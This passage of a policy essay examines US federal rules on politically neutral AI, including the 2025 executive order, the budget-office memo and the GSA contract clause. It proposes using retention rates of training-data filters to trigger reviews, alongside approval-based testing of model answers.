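US federal rules on politically neutral AI apply an outcome standard to a model's answers rather than to its training corpus. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, explains to agencies how to apply them.

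The memo requires agencies to ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report biased answers, and "model, system, and/or data cards". A data card might describe the corpus, but the memo notes that suppliers seldom produce all three kinds of card, so a model card with little about the corpus could be enough to comply. Agencies that want more can ask what the developer did during training that affects the accuracy of answers. They can also ask about changes made to comply with foreign laws, which might reveal political filtering. The memo does not tell them to ask for the mix of sources, the filtering rules or records of what the filters removed. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

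The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, has since drafted its own contract clause. The June 2026 draft addressed training data more directly. It listed the selection of training data as one way to introduce ideological content, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). It also let the government keep its tests for bias secret until it used the results against a supplier, whereas a procedural standard calls for public rules.

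The final version took effect in October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" is gone. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to design and train their models to be accurate and objective. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Will does not mention any duty to disclose training data.

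Publishing the data does bring one advantage, because the clause exempts "fully open" models from some requirements about foreign control that a contractor must otherwise pass on to its subcontractors. A model counts as fully open only if its training data is available for public inspection, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. The exemption is unrelated to political neutrality, and a company with a closed model is unlikely to publish its corpus for such a small benefit.

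Testing answers has a clear advantage over measuring the corpus because ordinary people can judge an answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) proposes that a neutral answer to a controversial question is one that people on opposing sides approve of as much as possible, and about equally. The study collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people on 20 issues. On every issue, some answers won high approval from both sides, even though they disagreed strongly about the issue. This test needs no baseline for how much text each side should have, but someone still has to choose the groups, and an answer that both sides like could be wrong.

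### Letting results trigger a review

A developer could combine the two standards by using outcomes to decide which rules need a review. It might announce in advance that it will review any rule that keeps one movement's pages at less than four-fifths of the rate for another. American hiring guidelines adopted a similar test in 1978, comparing the rates at which employers selected applicants from different groups. The filter keeps the Yellows' pages at half the Blues' rate, so a review would start without anyone deciding that the rates should be equal. The review could proceed like the appeals against rules described earlier, except that nobody would need to complain first.

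The review might find a better rule. The current one keeps 30,000 of the 200,000 pages in the table, and 24,000 of the pages it keeps are reports. Suppose the developer instead ranked reports and posts separately and kept the top 15% of each. If the classifier still treated the two movements alike within each type, the corpus would again contain 30,000 pages, with 15,000 from each movement. No program would have used a page's politics to decide whether to keep it.

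The new rule would also replace 12,000 reports with 12,000 posts, which might make the model worse. The developer could find out by training a small model on each version of the corpus. If the two models did equally well, the developer would have little reason to keep the old rule. If the model trained on the new version did worse, the developer could keep the old rule and publish the difference, so that the Yellows could argue about the actual loss in performance.

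Retention rates make a better trigger than shares of the corpus because they do not require a baseline and are less sensitive to mistakes in political labelling. A program that misses more left-leaning pages than right-leaning ones gives a distorted count of each. But if it misses the same proportion of kept and dropped left-leaning pages, their retention rate is still correct. The developer has to keep a sample of the dropped pages to compare with the kept ones.

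A retention rate doesn't cover pages that the crawler never reached, so the developer also needs to test the finished model. If Yellow supporters approved of a new model's answers much less than the old one's, the developer could look for the cause. It should start with the example answers used after the main training run, where Ceron and colleagues found the largest imbalance. For OLMo 3, these take up about 3 gigabytes, compared with about 4 terabytes for the main corpus, so they are far easier to inspect and change.

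The GSA clause already has a trigger of this kind. Suppliers must tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model's answers materially more biased. But the government's stated remedy is to suspend the model, and Will mentions no review of the rule that caused the problem.

Someone would still have to choose which movements to measure. If the developer tracked only the two largest parties, it could miss a filter that removed nearly everything from a smaller one. The developer might also adjust its filters until every rate was just above four-fifths, so it should publish the rates even when they don't trigger a review.
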